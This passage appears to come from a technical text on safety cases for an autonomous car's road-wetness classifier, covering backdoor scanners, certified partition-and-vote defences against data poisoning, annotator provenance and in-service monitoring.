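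Suppose the manufacturer thinks there is a 1% chance that its model has a backdoor. A scanner finds 80% of backdoors and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models. If the scan finds nothing, the chance of a backdoor falls to about 0.2%. But an attacker who can obtain the same scanner will try different triggers until one passes. If the scanner finds only 10% of backdoors made this way, a clean result lowers the chance from 1% to 0.95%.

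*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) states that defences such as data filtering often rely on heuristics and have failed against attackers who adapt to them. A safety argument that cites a scan result should therefore list the attacks the scanner can find, and should not rely on that result alone to claim that the model is clean.

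### Partition and vote

Certified training replaces the search for poison with a proof that a limited amount of it makes no difference. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced a fairly simple way to do this for neural networks:

1. A fixed rule, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, assigns each training example to one of *k* groups.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each group.
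3. For a new image, every model votes, and the class with the most votes wins.

An attacker who adds or deletes one training example changes only one group, and therefore at most one vote. One changed vote can reduce the winner's lead over another class by two. If the winning class has *n*(1) votes and its closest rival has *n*(2), the result cannot change as long as the number of added or deleted examples is at most

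(*n*(1) − *n*(2)) / 2, rounded down

If the rival would win a tie, its count goes up by one. For example, 50 models classify the flooded dip. Forty vote "water", eight vote "dry" and two vote "wet", and "dry" wins ties. The limit is (40 − 9)/2, rounded down to 15. After 15 changed votes "water" still leads by 25 to 23, but a sixteenth could produce a tie, which "dry" would win.

In this version, relabelling an image counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another. If the attacker can change only labels, the developer can assign images to groups without looking at the labels, so that one false label affects only one group. The models can also share features learned from all the images without using the labels, which makes each model more accurate.

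Levine and Feizi tested both versions on a German traffic sign dataset with 39,209 training images. "Tolerated changes" is the largest number of changes at which at least half of the test images have a correct label that provably stays the same.

| Version | Groups | Tolerated changes | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added or deleted examples | 50 | 20 | 73.9% | 89.2% |
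| Added or deleted examples | 100 | 4 | 35.6% | 55.9% |
| Changed labels only | 50 | 25 | 96.4% | 97.1% |
| Changed labels only | 400 | 176 | 83.6% | 95.8% |

With more groups, an attacker has to change more votes, but each model learns from fewer images. In the first version, going from 50 to 100 groups made the models so poor that the guarantee became weaker. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) suggests estimating the largest useful number of groups by comparing the size of the dataset with the amount of data one model needs. In the running case, which has only 6,000 images, 50 groups would leave each model about 20 pictures of water.

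The figure of 176 tolerated labels comes from traffic signs, which are designed to be easy to tell apart. Models that often confuse water with wet road would give closer votes and smaller guarantees, so they might not tolerate the 120 labels that the corrupt annotator flipped, even though both datasets have about 1,000 images per class. The general version tolerates only 20 changes. It counts an altered image as two changes, so an attack on the scale of Parsons and Li's 16 altered lidar frames would count as 32 and exceed that limit.

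*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) describes a later method in which several models share each training example in a controlled way. On traffic signs, this raised the share of certified test images by up to 4.77 percentage points without lowering accuracy.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues made a larger change by calculating how many false labels it would take to turn each model's vote, and from that the fewest that would change the overall result. The usual guarantee assumes that one false label is enough to turn a vote, which is often far too pessimistic. Suppose ten models vote eight to two for "water", and "dry" again wins ties. The attacker has to turn three models, so the usual method tolerates two false labels. If turning each model takes 30 false labels, the true limit is 89. On CIFAR-10, a standard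 set of small photographs, the median number of false labels tolerated was up to 26.5% higher for ten groups with this calculation than for 1,000 groups without it. However, the exact calculation applies to idealised, infinitely wide networks, and existing methods for ordinary networks give much looser limits.

A certificate of this kind also covers backdoors. For an image of a flooded road with the trigger beside it, the certificate guarantees that training without the poisoned examples would have produced the same vote, provided there were no more of them than the limit. The vote may still be wrong, because models trained on clean data also misclassify puddles.

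The proof requires that the same training data always produce the same model. Levine and Feizi ensure this by sorting the images before training and fixing the random seed.

Because the limit depends only on the votes, the car can calculate it for every new image. A planner could accept "dry" only if, say, 50 false labels could not change the result, and otherwise slow down. Running 400 complete networks in a car would be impractical, but in the label-only version for traffic signs, the models share one feature network and differ only in a simple final layer. That version assumes that the images themselves are trustworthy, so it does not protect against images that contain a trigger.

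The manufacturer still has to justify the number of bad examples it assumes, and provenance records can help. Levine and Feizi assign examples to groups by image, so an annotator who falsifies 500 labels can affect every group. If each annotator's examples all went into a single group, that person could change only one vote, however many labels they falsified. By the same calculation, the vote of 40 to 8 would then tolerate 15 corrupt annotators. The drawback is that each model might learn one annotator's habits. The guarantee also fails if one person can work under several names.

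### Monitoring in service

After the earlier steps address whether the label is wrong, monitoring deals with what happens if it is. Burton distinguishes design measures from those that work during operation, such as plausibility checks, redundant calculations and the rejection of unfamiliar inputs. The National Academies expects run-time monitoring to become more important for learned components, because the usual ways of checking code may not be enough.

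Rejecting unfamiliar inputs is a doubtful defence against poisoning. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs often rely on the network's internal features, and a network tends to learn only the features its training task requires. A backdoored network has learned to associate the trigger with the label "dry", so the detector may not reject an image of a flooded road with the trigger. A check that uses a different source, such as the earlier rule that slows the car whenever the rain sensor detects rain, does not have this weakness. That rule supports the claim that a wrong label does not lead to a crash, at least while it is raining.

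The wheel-slip records suggested earlier for a trial release support a weaker claim, that the manufacturer would notice a problem. Suppose one misreading in 100 produces a record. The whole fleet approaches standing water about 8,200 times a day on average. A clean classifier that misreads 3% of puddles would then produce two or three records a day, and the poisoned one, which misreads 38%, would produce about 31. But a backdoor would probably escape notice, as in the trial.

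A long period without incidents, like a test without failures, cannot rule out a failure that an attacker has yet to trigger. If the fleet crossed 300,000 puddles without a problem, the failure rate on such crossings would be below about 0.001%, but an attacker may not have put up the sign yet. The manufacturer should therefore decide in advance how to respond to a suspicious record. It could first instruct all cars to ignore the label "dry" in wet weather, which requires no retraining. It could then use the provenance records to find the data behind the error, train a new model without that data, and collect the evidence again for the new model.
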